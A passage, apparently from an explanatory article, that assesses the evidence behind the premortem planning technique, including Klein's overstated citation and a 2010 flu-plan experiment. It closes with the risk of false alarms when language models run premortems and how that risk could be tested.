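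In research from 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events that were either certain or only possible, and either past or future. People gave more reasons when the event was certain, but placing it in the past made little difference. The researchers did not test whether the reasons were correct. Klein overstated these findings when he cited them in support of the method, writing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

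In a later experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the team was overconfident, but a method that lowered confidence in every plan, good or bad, would have produced the same result in this experiment.

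A premortem can't supply knowledge that nobody taking part has. It can also make a vivid but unlikely failure seem more probable than it is, so the team still has to decide which of the failures it lists are worth addressing.

False alarms are probably more likely when a language model does the premortem, because it can explain the failure of any plan it is given. Fort suspects that asking the small models to look for vulnerabilities partly coaxed them into finding some, and a premortem does this on purpose. A fair test would give people and models flawed plans along with repaired versions, and compare the catch rates and false alarm rates of a premortem and an ordinary review.
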